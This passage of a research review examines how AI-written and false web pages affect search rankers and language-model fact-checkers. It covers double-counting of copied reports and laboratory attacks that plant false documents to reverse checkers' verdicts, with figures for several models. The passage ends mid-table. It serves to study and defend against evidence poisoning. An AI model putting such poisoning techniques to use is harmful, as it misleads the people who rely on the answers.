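Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company Naver, measured how far the exposure share can differ from the pool share in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google's search service. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, wrote twenty more pages per question. Adding these one at a time raised the pool share of synthetic pages from zero to 67%. At each stage, a ranker chose ten pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. The researchers ran the experiment once with BM25 as the ranker and once with GPT-5-nano. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the pages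 and answers with the reference answers in MS MARCO.

The study used two sets of synthetic pages. To make the fluent set, the model combined several real pages into one article optimised for search engines, as a content farm might. To make the false set, it wrote articles without seeing the real pages and then replaced some facts with plausible wrong ones.

The table gives the exposure share, which here means the percentage of synthetic pages among the ten retrieved. If a neutral ranker drew ten pages at random, the exposure share would on average equal the pool share.

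| Ranker and pages added | Pool share 33% | Pool share 50% | Pool share 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranker, either set | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| BM25, fluent pages | 43% | 68% | 81% |
| Language model, fluent pages | 45% | 76% | 80% |
| BM25, false pages | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Language model, false pages | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

When fluent synthetic pages made up 67% of the pool, the highest share tested, a neutral ranker would have retrieved 6.7 of them in its top ten, and BM25 retrieved 8.1. Volume therefore explains most of the result, and BM25's preference for synthetic pages added 1.4 pages. A synthetic page was still about twice as likely as a real one to reach the top ten (about 40% versus 19%). The language model's preference was strongest at a pool share of 50%, where it retrieved 7.6 synthetic pages instead of the neutral 5. Yu and colleagues write that the language model's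 exposure share stayed above BM25's throughout, but it was slightly lower at 67%.

Ranking the fluent synthetic pages higher had some justification, because GPT-5-mini rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the real pages. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% under both rankers, even though up to 87% of the pages cited in the answers were synthetic. Monitoring accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the change in sources. But the synthetic pages all drew on the same ten real pages, so agreement among eight of them was not independent confirmation. If one of the real pages had contained an error, several synthetic pages might have repeated it in different words.

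The false pages did much worse. BM25 retrieved 1.9 of them per question at the highest pool share, far below the neutral 6.7, and the language model put them in only nine of 10,000 places. BM25's exposure share fell from 24% to 19% as the researchers added more false pages. If the scores were fixed, adding false pages could never reduce their number in the top ten, so the scores must have changed, perhaps because BM25's rarity weights depend on the collection.

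Under BM25, answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the false pages, but chance could explain much of it. With the language-model ranker, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.6% when false pages filled only two places in 10,000, then rose to 69.0%. The answers almost never cited the false pages, even when BM25 had retrieved them.

The language-model ranker rejected nearly all of the "false" pages, including nearly all of the 38% that GPT-5-mini rated correct. It must have been responding mainly to something other than falsehood, such as poor writing or weak relevance. The result therefore does not show that language models can filter out lies. The model that wrote these pages had not seen the real ones, so its pages may have strayed from the question. The "correct" label is also loose. Google had ranked the real pages highly, yet almost half of them failed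 the test, probably because many did not contain the reference answer.

The experiment did not test false pages that were as relevant and well written as the fluent set. Yu and colleagues chose a small model because content farms want cheap text, but better models are getting cheaper. MS MARCO's questions are also old, so GPT-5-nano had probably learned many of the answers in training, and each question came with ten real pages. In the Dunmere example, there are only five real pages and no model has learned the answer.

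### Do rankers prefer machine-written text?

Yu and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether rankers prefer machine-written text as such, because GPT-5-mini also rated the fluent synthetic pages correct more often than the real ones. Testing that requires two versions of a page with the same content. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had language models rewrite two collections of human text, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. One collection was SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts that support or refute them. People who compared samples of the two versions nearly always found them equally relevant.

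The embedding ranker TAS-B put a relevant machine-written abstract first for 31.7% of the SciFact claims and a relevant human-written one first for 20.0%. BM25 favoured human text, by 26.7% to 21.0%, as expected from a ranker that favours the wording of human queries. The gap was largest for monoT5, a neural model that reorders the first results. It favoured machine-written text by 39.7% to 19.7%.

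Dai and colleagues suggested that neural rankers process machine-written text more easily because it is more predictable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed this explanation in *Perplexity Trap*. (Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.) If the explanation were right, the preference for machine-written text would be built into these rankers and difficult to avoid.

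Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, pointed out that the embedding rankers in the original test had all been trained on MS MARCO. They tested one of them, Contriever, before and after that training. Before the MS MARCO training, Contriever ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 27.7% of the SciFact claims and a machine-written one first for 22.7%. Afterwards, it ranked a human-written abstract first for 24.0% and a machine-written one for 31.0%. Other rankers without the training showed no consistent preference. Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity, measured with the rankers' own networks, agreed with relevance about as often as chance.

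A larger comparison supports the view that training causes rankers to prefer machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 rankers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant favoured machine-written text on every collection, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The other eight gave mixed results.

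The researchers think the rankers learned to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO were on average more fluent than the rest, so this shortcut could improve a ranker's training score. It would also favor machine-written text, which is fluent too. In their simplified account, a page's score is roughly the sum of one part for its meaning and another for surface features such as fluency. Perplexity explains little of the surface part, since its correlation with the rankers' scores was only between -0.02 and -0.03. The researchers also found a direction in the embeddings that separates machine-written from human text. Removing it from each page's embedding reduced the preference for machine-written text to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the ranker.

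The preference for machine-written text is small compared with the effect of volume. Across five of the collections, the relevance-trained rankers gave machine-written text an average of 55% to 58% of the top five places, weighted by rank, compared with 50% under equal treatment. In Dunmere, false pages make up 90% of the pool whether people or machines wrote them.

Language models used as rankers may not share the preference for rewritten text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference in one setup, either in the model that ranked the passages or in the one that graded them. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models told who wrote each source can favour human authors when they attribute their answers. This tendency offers little protection against misinformation flooding, because the pages involved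 seldom state accurately who or what wrote them.

### What real searches return

Laboratory pools leave out links, spam filters and website reputation. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four deployed systems: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector classed about 16% of the sources these systems cited as AI-generated. Graphite estimated that about half of new English articles were AI-generated, so deployed systems do not seem to amplify synthetic text the way Yu and colleagues' rankers did. The comparison is rough, because the chatbots also cite older pages and official sites, and an AI-written source may be accurate.

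The measured share of propaganda in search results varies even more with the choice of query. Kuznetsova and colleagues searched for "ukraine biolabs" in four languages in June 2022, when Russia was promoting a false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The story appeared in 33% of Google's results, 44% of Bing's and 70% of those from Yandex, the largest Russian search engine. These figures include pages that mentioned the story without promoting it. All three engines returned more false stories for searches in Russian. An earlier study they cite found that only 1.5% of the top ten results in 2016 searches for US congressional candidates came from known fake-news sites.

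A search engine's nationality does not reliably predict its results. *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) compared Google and Yandex on popular searches in Russia. Google returned Russian state-controlled media at a higher absolute rate, but Yandex ranked them higher relative to the amount of news it returned.

The broadest measurement is *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages. The researchers chose twenty recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the idea that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe, and wrote two queries for each, one repeating the narrative and one asking about the subject neutrally. Automated browsers in six countries sent the queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo on 29 and 30 January 2024. Trained annotators then read a sample of the pages and judged whether each supported the narrative.

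Overall, 18% did, ranging from 8% in Hindi to 36% in Russian. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary searches, because 53% of the sampled results came from queries that already repeated the propaganda. The annotators' agreement was only moderate. The searches also predate most of the Pravda network's growth, so they don't measure how its fifteen million articles have since affected search results.

The supporting pages were often on respectable sites. Tonneau and colleagues checked these pages against a combined list of known propaganda websites, which covered only 35% of them. Of the 251 pages not covered, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions hurt Europe but not Russia. Its author may have reached that view independently of any Russian operation, so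 a page that supports a pro-Kremlin narrative is not necessarily a product of flooding.

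## Why repetition is taken for corroboration

Suppose the language model that gives the verdict receives eight pages about Dunmere, all reporting that the hospital closed. Their agreement corroborates the closure only if the publishers learned of it independently.

### When agreement is evidence

Bayes' rule shows exactly how much independence matters. Let *C* be the claim that the hospital closed, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two reports of the closure. The odds on the claim, given both reports, are

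$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid C)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid C,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }C,E_1)}$$

The right-hand side is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone reads a report, multiplied by one likelihood ratio per report. Each ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the hospital closed than if it stayed open. The ratio for *E*₂ takes into account that *E*₁ already exists.

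Suppose two outlets report that a hospital has closed. If the second reporter worked independently, her report has the same likelihood ratio it would have had alone, and the two reports' ratios multiply. But if the second outlet copies whatever the first one prints, then once the first report is published, the copy is equally likely whether or not the hospital closed. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it doesn't change the odds.

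Hospitals rarely close, so suppose the prior odds that one has closed are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and that a report of a closure is three times as likely to appear if the closure happened than if it didn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 99, or about 3%, and ten copies of that report leave the probability at 3%. Ten independent reports would multiply the prior odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the probability to 99.8%.

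A checker that counts ten copies as ten sources will therefore rate a claim as almost certain when it should rate it as very unlikely. Reading an accurate page too would barely help. If the list of visiting hours is twenty times as likely to be online when the hospital is open as when it is closed, finding it lowers the checker's estimate that the hospital is closed only from 99.8% to 96.8%.

A likelihood ratio of 3 is also too high for a planted story. If someone would have invented the closure whether or not it happened, even their first page is no evidence for it. But the checker hasn't identified the page as planted, so it can only go by how reliable such pages usually are.

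Many real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. An editor who throws out agency stories that look wrong adds a little evidence by printing one, and two reporters may interview the same misinformed official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for such cases. If the errors of *k* sources have correlation *ρ* (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), and the errors follow a normal distribution, the sources are worth

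$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent reports, which would raise the probability of the Dunmere closure to about 16%. However many such reports appeared, they could never be worth more than 3.3 independent ones, or raise the probability above 28%.

Honest newspapers also often copy one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of them. They consider this a minimum because their sample held only about 28% of the archive and must have missed many matching articles. In a labelled sample of 123 genuine copies, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. A reader who finds a story in five newspapers may therefore have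 found a single agency report, which may well be right, but the other four printings don't make it more likely to be true.

### What the pages say and who published them

Early research on how language models choose between conflicting pages looked at the pages' text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web passages on contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Editing a passage to make it more relevant to the question made the model agree with it more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made the model agree with it less often.

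The models in that study, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now long out of date. They were also given only two passages at a time, without web addresses or dates, so the study can't show whether the number of sources affected their answers. But its result suggests that wording a false page like the rumour, which already makes the page easier to retrieve, may also make a model more likely to rely on it.

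Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how naming a source affects which of two conflicting answers a model chooses. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. The people, buildings and organisations in the tables were fictional, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers tested thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They first measured how likely each model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

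The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the thirteen ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All thirteen favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had much weaker effects.

These preferences would often help a checker. In Dunmere, they would favour the regional health service over an anonymous account, and they would give no advantage to the Pravda network's Telegram channels, which hardly anyone follows. But follower counts are a poor guide to accuracy, and people can buy followers.

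### Two sources or two tables

The models stopped preferring the government source when conflicting information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with conflicting information from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table below shows how much each arrangement changed the models' source preference from the baseline of one account and one table.

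| Social media side | Accounts | Tables | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two accounts named on the same table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Most of the apparent effect of a majority came from repeated text. Showing the models one account's table twice, with no new source, moved their preference by 30 points, compared with only 6 points for adding a second source without another copy of the table. If the models had been counting sources, the repeated table would have had no effect, and two accounts would have had about the same effect whether or not they shared a table.

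All thirteen models chose social media's answer over the government's when the social media table appeared twice, whether one account or two had supplied it. When two accounts shared one table, the models chose the government's answer. Their preference for the government source was consistent but sometimes small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, it was 3.4 points, about a tenth of the effect of repetition.

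It is less clear how much two separate accounts should have swayed the models, which couldn't tell from the prompt whether these were two witnesses or one person with two accounts. The condition with one account is better evidence of a mistake, because an account can't corroborate its own table.

When a table with no source appeared twice, most models preferred it to a conflicting table with a source. This effect of repetition was stronger when neither table had a source, so naming sources gives some protection.

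The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original order of preference. Further training of one small model worked better.

It is unclear how well these results apply to a working fact-checker. The models had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. The evidence came as short tables, whereas a fact-checker reads articles that vary in length and detail. None of the models was a leading commercial one, even at the time of the tests.

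Forcing the models to choose matters especially because a careful reader would often decline to pick between two equally plausible tables. In a separate test, the researchers let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most models rarely did, although the largest Qwen and Llama models gave that reply a probability of about 30% to 60%. Eleven of the thirteen models still ranked the sources in the same order. That test didn't include repeated tables, so it doesn't show whether being able to abstain would have reduced the effect of repetition.

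### Newer models

Metales and colleagues tested repetition with fewer of these restrictions. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed them to four models as news reports from invented outlets. No report contradicted the claim. Each model had to answer "true" or "false", and the table gives the percentage of claims that each model judged true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
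|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted far more claims after three copies of a report than after one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could hardly raise its rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be chance. But the true-or-false test had mostly hidden the effect of copying on this model. When the researchers also allowed it to answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

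Different wording from different outlets is some sign of independent reporting, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reason to give it more weight. But the sign is weak, because anyone can now easily reword a page with a language model. When a note identified the three versions as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was still 97%.

A note that the three identical copies came from one source had little effect on Llama or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims that came with it. Three copies from one source should be exactly as convincing as one report, which Gemini had accepted 64% of the time, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note. A checker that reacted this way would reject accurate agency stories just because several newspapers had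 printed them.

Three copies of a claim had less effect when they came from one outlet than when they came from three. With one outlet, Llama accepted 0% of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeating a table from a single account influenced every model, including the same small Llama. The tasks may explain the difference. The models in that study had to choose between two answers, so repetition could decide which one they chose, whereas the models in this experiment could reject the claim.

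The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were their only evidence. They were more resistant to false versions of well-known facts, where three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. This resistance also made them slow to accept genuine news about familiar subjects, and it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar subject such as the Dunmere hospital.

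Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and ran with the smallest reasoning allowance it permits. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-6 Sol. In its 500 fictional scenarios, sources disagree about a fact, and the text states which original observation each message came from. The researchers first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker a separate observation. The table shows the change in five models' choices at each step, in percentage points.

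| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |

A separate observation had the largest effect in all eleven models with usable results. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal of responding only to the separate observation. Claude Opus 4.7 gave noticeable weight to repetition. GPT-6 Sol trusted a report less when it was repeated, although a duplicate is no reason to doubt the original.

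GPT-6 Sol's use of independence also depended on what other information it had. In another part of the study, when Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' past accuracy as well as their independence, GPT-6 Sol almost always followed the source with the better record. Independence changed its choices by only 0.7 points, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4 and 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Shao and colleagues tested whether newer models give dependent reports exactly the right weight. Their puzzles had two sources with three reports each, and every report was correct 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702. (The formula for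 normal errors gives 1.875, because it treats the reports as measurements and not as yes-or-no answers.)

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run without reasoning, counted the three reports as 2.9 independent ones when they were in effect copies. In the Dunmere example, that error would raise the probability of a closure from 1% to about 20%, instead of the correct 3%. GPT-6 Luna, also run without reasoning, gave the reports too little weight when they were partly dependent on each other. Both models that did well used reasoning, but they were also larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size.

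Current models can therefore discount copies correctly when the prompt explains how the reports are related, but web pages seldom explain this. A page that copies the Dunmere story might credit "local sources" or nobody, so the checker would have to work out the connection from the wording, dates and publishers. Neither study of the newer models tested whether they could do this.

A model can also identify the better source and still not use that information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change at all when the researchers swapped the two sources' records. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a similar gap in twelve models that were shown answers proposed by tools, documents or users. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to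 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A checker might therefore recognise that eight pages share a source and still return "supported", so asking it whether the pages are independent isn't enough to show that it will use the answer.

### The illusory truth effect

People are also more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the original 1977 experiment, students rated the truth of sixty plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to repeated statements, whether true or false. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) reviews later studies in which a single earlier exposure made false news headlines seem more accurate, and in which repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what people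 already knew. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

Schuster and colleagues compare their result to this effect, but the evidence that models share it is mixed. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reported it in an OpenAI model that is no longer available. Bouleimen and colleagues tested four small, newer models. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds that all included the same statement. It then rated that statement and some new ones for truth, importance, interest and sentiment.

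Only Gemma-3-4B showed a clear version of the human effect. Repetition made Qwen2.5-7B rate statements higher on every scale, so the change was not specific to truth. Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly higher truth ratings but lower ratings on other scales, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. The task also differed from fact-checking because the models were not asked to weigh the posts as evidence.

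The comparison with people also fails because a model with eight copies in its prompt has all of them available at once. It could compare the texts and detect that they match, without relying on a vague sense of familiarity. Metales and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they attributed identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50% of the false claims, compared with 76% when the same copies were attributed to unknown outlets. It may have treated identical text from three rival organisations as a reason for doubt.

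More copies do not always persuade a model further. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer false claims after ten copies than after three. Kawada and Kellis found that the combined effect of repeated evidence was smaller than the sum of the individual effects. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) describes experiments that repeated an assertion after a question, without supporting evidence. With enough repetition, some answers were certain to change, but others stayed the same however often the assertion appeared. For some models, three copies of the Dunmere story may be at least as persuasive as ten, and the other seven would mainly crowd out accurate pages.

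## Laboratory tests of fact-checkers on polluted evidence

To measure how much false pages change verdicts, researchers run a checker on claims with known answers, add false documents to its evidence, and run it again. In most of these tests, a few false documents cause most of the drop in accuracy, because the checker reads only a few passages and a false one about the exact claim is easy to retrieve.

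### Early experiments

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, tested three checkers on FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia. They used GROVER, a language model trained to imitate news, to write ten articles about each claim. This added nearly a million paragraphs to the 5.4 million from Wikipedia, making up about 16% of the combined pool. The correct verdict on every test claim was "refuted" or "not enough information". The table shows the percentage of claims that each checker got right.

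| Checker | Clean evidence | One false sentence retrieved | No limit on false sentences | False articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73% | 35% | 29% | 21% |
| KGAT | 71% | 34% | 29% | 23% |
| MLA | 76% | 61% | 52% | 29% |

A single false sentence caused nearly 90% of the accuracy loss in the fact-checkers CorefBERT and KGAT. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers replaced the false sentences with random ones from Wikipedia, so the loss came mainly from the false sentences' content rather than from the evidence they displaced.

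Accuracy fell most on claims without good evidence. MLA's accuracy fell from 73% to 32% on claims that Wikipedia could not settle, but only from 79% to 72% on claims that Wikipedia could refute. Du and colleagues connect the larger drop to data voids, where nothing contradicts the false page.

In another test, adding 74 million real news documents that shared keywords with the claims lowered the scores of KGAT and CorefBERT by only about three points. Almost every claim matched at least one of these documents, but few of the documents would have been about the claim itself, because FEVER claims are typically about details that journalists rarely cover, such as the year in which a professional wrestling event began.

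Experiments on question answering had the same result. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) mixed altered passages into a million real ones from Wikipedia and tested five programs that read five passages per question. The programs gave 8% fewer right answers on average when altered passages made up 0.2% of the collection, and about 22% fewer at 4%. When the false passages concerned the test questions themselves, right answers fell by 53% even though those passages made up only 1% of the collection.

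A more accurate ranker found more of the real answers in the clean collection, but it was also better at finding the false ones, and the program using it lost a larger fraction of its right answers. Human readers answered 87% of questions correctly when given a real passage and three unrelated ones, but only 69% when the other three were altered versions of the real passage. The best program's accuracy fell from 87% to 75%.

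Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, added much less misinformation, one GPT-3.5-written document per question, or at most 0.1% of the collection. Ordinary false articles reduced correct answers by 14% to 20% on questions about Wikipedia's contents and by 33% to 59% on questions about COVID-19 news, for which the collection held less useful material. Text written only to mislead software reduced correct answers by up to 87%. Giving the programs more passages to read did not weaken the effect.

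In one condition, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a background article without requesting anything false. The model's own mistakes still reduced correct answers to news questions by 15% to 39%. A content farm that did not intend to deceive anyone could have a similar effect.

The FEVER checkers in these experiments were small programs trained to label a few sentences, whereas a current checker uses a language model that can plan searches, compare pages and recall a great deal from training. False text has also improved since GROVER, which produced an article about sugary drinks in India that mentioned a nonsensical "cone-by-one" kind of survey question.

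### Modern checkers on AVeriTeC

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DEFAME, InFact and a simple RAG checker that searches once, with the claim as its query. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. For each checker, the researchers kept only the claims it had correctly supported or refuted, which left 265 to 274 of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set.

Each claim came with an average of 823 pieces of stored web evidence. The researchers added false pieces equal to 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of that number (roughly 8, 16, 33 or 66 per claim). The table covers plain false evidence, which a language model wrote in pieces of at most 30 words. A verdict counts as reversed if it changed from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa.

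| Checker | Measure | 1% added | 2% added | 4% added | 8% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | Verdicts reversed | 24.5% | 34.2% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | Exposure share | 48.1% | 62.3% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| InFact | Verdicts reversed | 31.8% | 38.3% | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| InFact | Exposure share | 20.5% | 35.4% | 49.7% | 61.4% |
| Simple RAG | Verdicts reversed | 25.7% | 38.1% | 50.9% | 56.6% |
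| Simple RAG | Exposure share | 52.2% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 82.8% |

Almost half of the evidence DEFAME retrieved was false, although false evidence made up only 1% of the pool. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, false pages made up 67% of the pool but only 19% of the results BM25 retrieved. The difference is probably due to how much closely related evidence the false material had to outrank. Yu and colleagues' pool included ten pages that Google had returned for the same question, whereas little else in DEFAME's pool closely matched the exact AVeriTeC claim that the eight false statements were about.

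DEFAME's reversals leveled off at 42.4%. The first eight false statements per claim reversed about a quarter of its verdicts, but going from 33 statements to 66 reversed no more overall. One reason is that the checker retrieves only five results per search. Doubling the dose from 4% to 8% raised the exposure share by six points, or about 0.3 more false statements in every five results. The remaining verdicts were probably also harder to change, either because the model remembered the answer or one accurate passage was decisive. Evidence tailored to a particular checker did more damage at every dose, so the plateau is the limit for plain false text, and a checker can be misled more often than that.

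Checkers can also go wrong without reversing a verdict. If answers of "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" count as errors, the highest dose made DEFAME wrong on 53.5% of the claims, InFact on 62.4% and the simple checker on 69.4%. Some of these answers are defensible, since the evidence the checker had did conflict.

The selection of claims may inflate all these figures a little, because a language model's answers vary between runs. A checker that got a claim right once might get it wrong the next time, even with the same evidence.

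The *AVeriTeC* dataset also affects the results. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models choose "refuted" too often on this dataset, which probably makes true claims easier to overturn than false ones. The percentages above combine both kinds of claim. The same study found that the relevant evidence in AVeriTeC is often scattered over several documents, whereas a planted statement can give its false answer in one sentence.

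### Why splitting a claim helps

At the highest dose, plain false evidence reversed 57% of the simple checker's verdicts but only 42% of DEFAME's and 43% of InFact's. He and colleagues attribute the difference to sub-questions. One example is the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. False statements about the letter closely match the claim. But a checker that also searches for where the story first appeared will find Scoopertino, a satirical Apple news site, and the false statements don't help answer that sub-question.

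InFact's exposure shares fit this explanation. Its sub-questions retrieved far less false evidence than the simple checker's single search, 20% compared with 52% at the lowest dose. DEFAME retrieved nearly as much as the simple checker, so most of its advantage must come from how it uses the evidence.

InFact did better than the simple checker only at doses above 2%. With 1% added, it had more verdicts reversed (31.8% against 25.7%), and with 2% the two were level. With so few claims, the gap at 1% could be due to chance. It could also arise because InFact accepts the first page that answers a sub-question, and one wrong answer may be enough to change the verdict.

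### A few false passages among ten

In He and colleagues' experiment, false evidence often made up most of what was retrieved. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept it to at most five of the ten passages their checker retrieved for each claim. They used 100 claims from each of four datasets, and GPT-4o had judged all 400 correctly on clean evidence.

Adding one passage of plain false text reversed 10% of GPT-4o's verdicts on FEVER. Two passages reversed 23%, three 32%, four 38% and five 37%, so the effect levelled off while at least half of the evidence was still clean. Verdicts on claims about climate change were easier to reverse, with 24% reversed by one passage and 55% by five. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, one passage reversed 20% of verdicts on FEVER, twice the share for GPT-4o, but five passages reversed only 30%. Each figure is based on 100 claims, so differences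 of a few percentage points mean little.

The checker's uncertainty affected the results more than adding one passage did. In a separate test on FEVER with more persuasive text, Wu and colleagues reversed 52% of the verdicts that GPT-4o got right both from memory and from clean evidence. When GPT-4o could not settle a claim from either source, the false passages produced the intended verdict 98% of the time. The Dunmere case is closer to these unsettled claims than to the ones GPT-4o got right, because no model can tell from memory whether Dunmere's hospital is open, and the accurate pages contain no direct statement about the closure.

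A GPT-4o agent, which decides what to search for and when to stop, was no safer. With five of the more persuasive passages added per claim, it gave the intended wrong verdict on 88% to 94% of claims. It retrieved nearly all the planted passages even though it wrote its own queries.

### Stronger models in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 used stronger models than GPT-4o. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models in four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds per question. The researchers then put one false article at the top of the first search results.

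*DRNOISE* (2026) also added a single false document, this time to a closed collection. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must answer a question that no single accurate record answers. For example, to find which supplier both held a safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time, the agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival logs. The false document, such as a short review in a trade publication, directly names the wrong supplier.

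| Experiment | Model | Right answers, clean | Right answers, one false document added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

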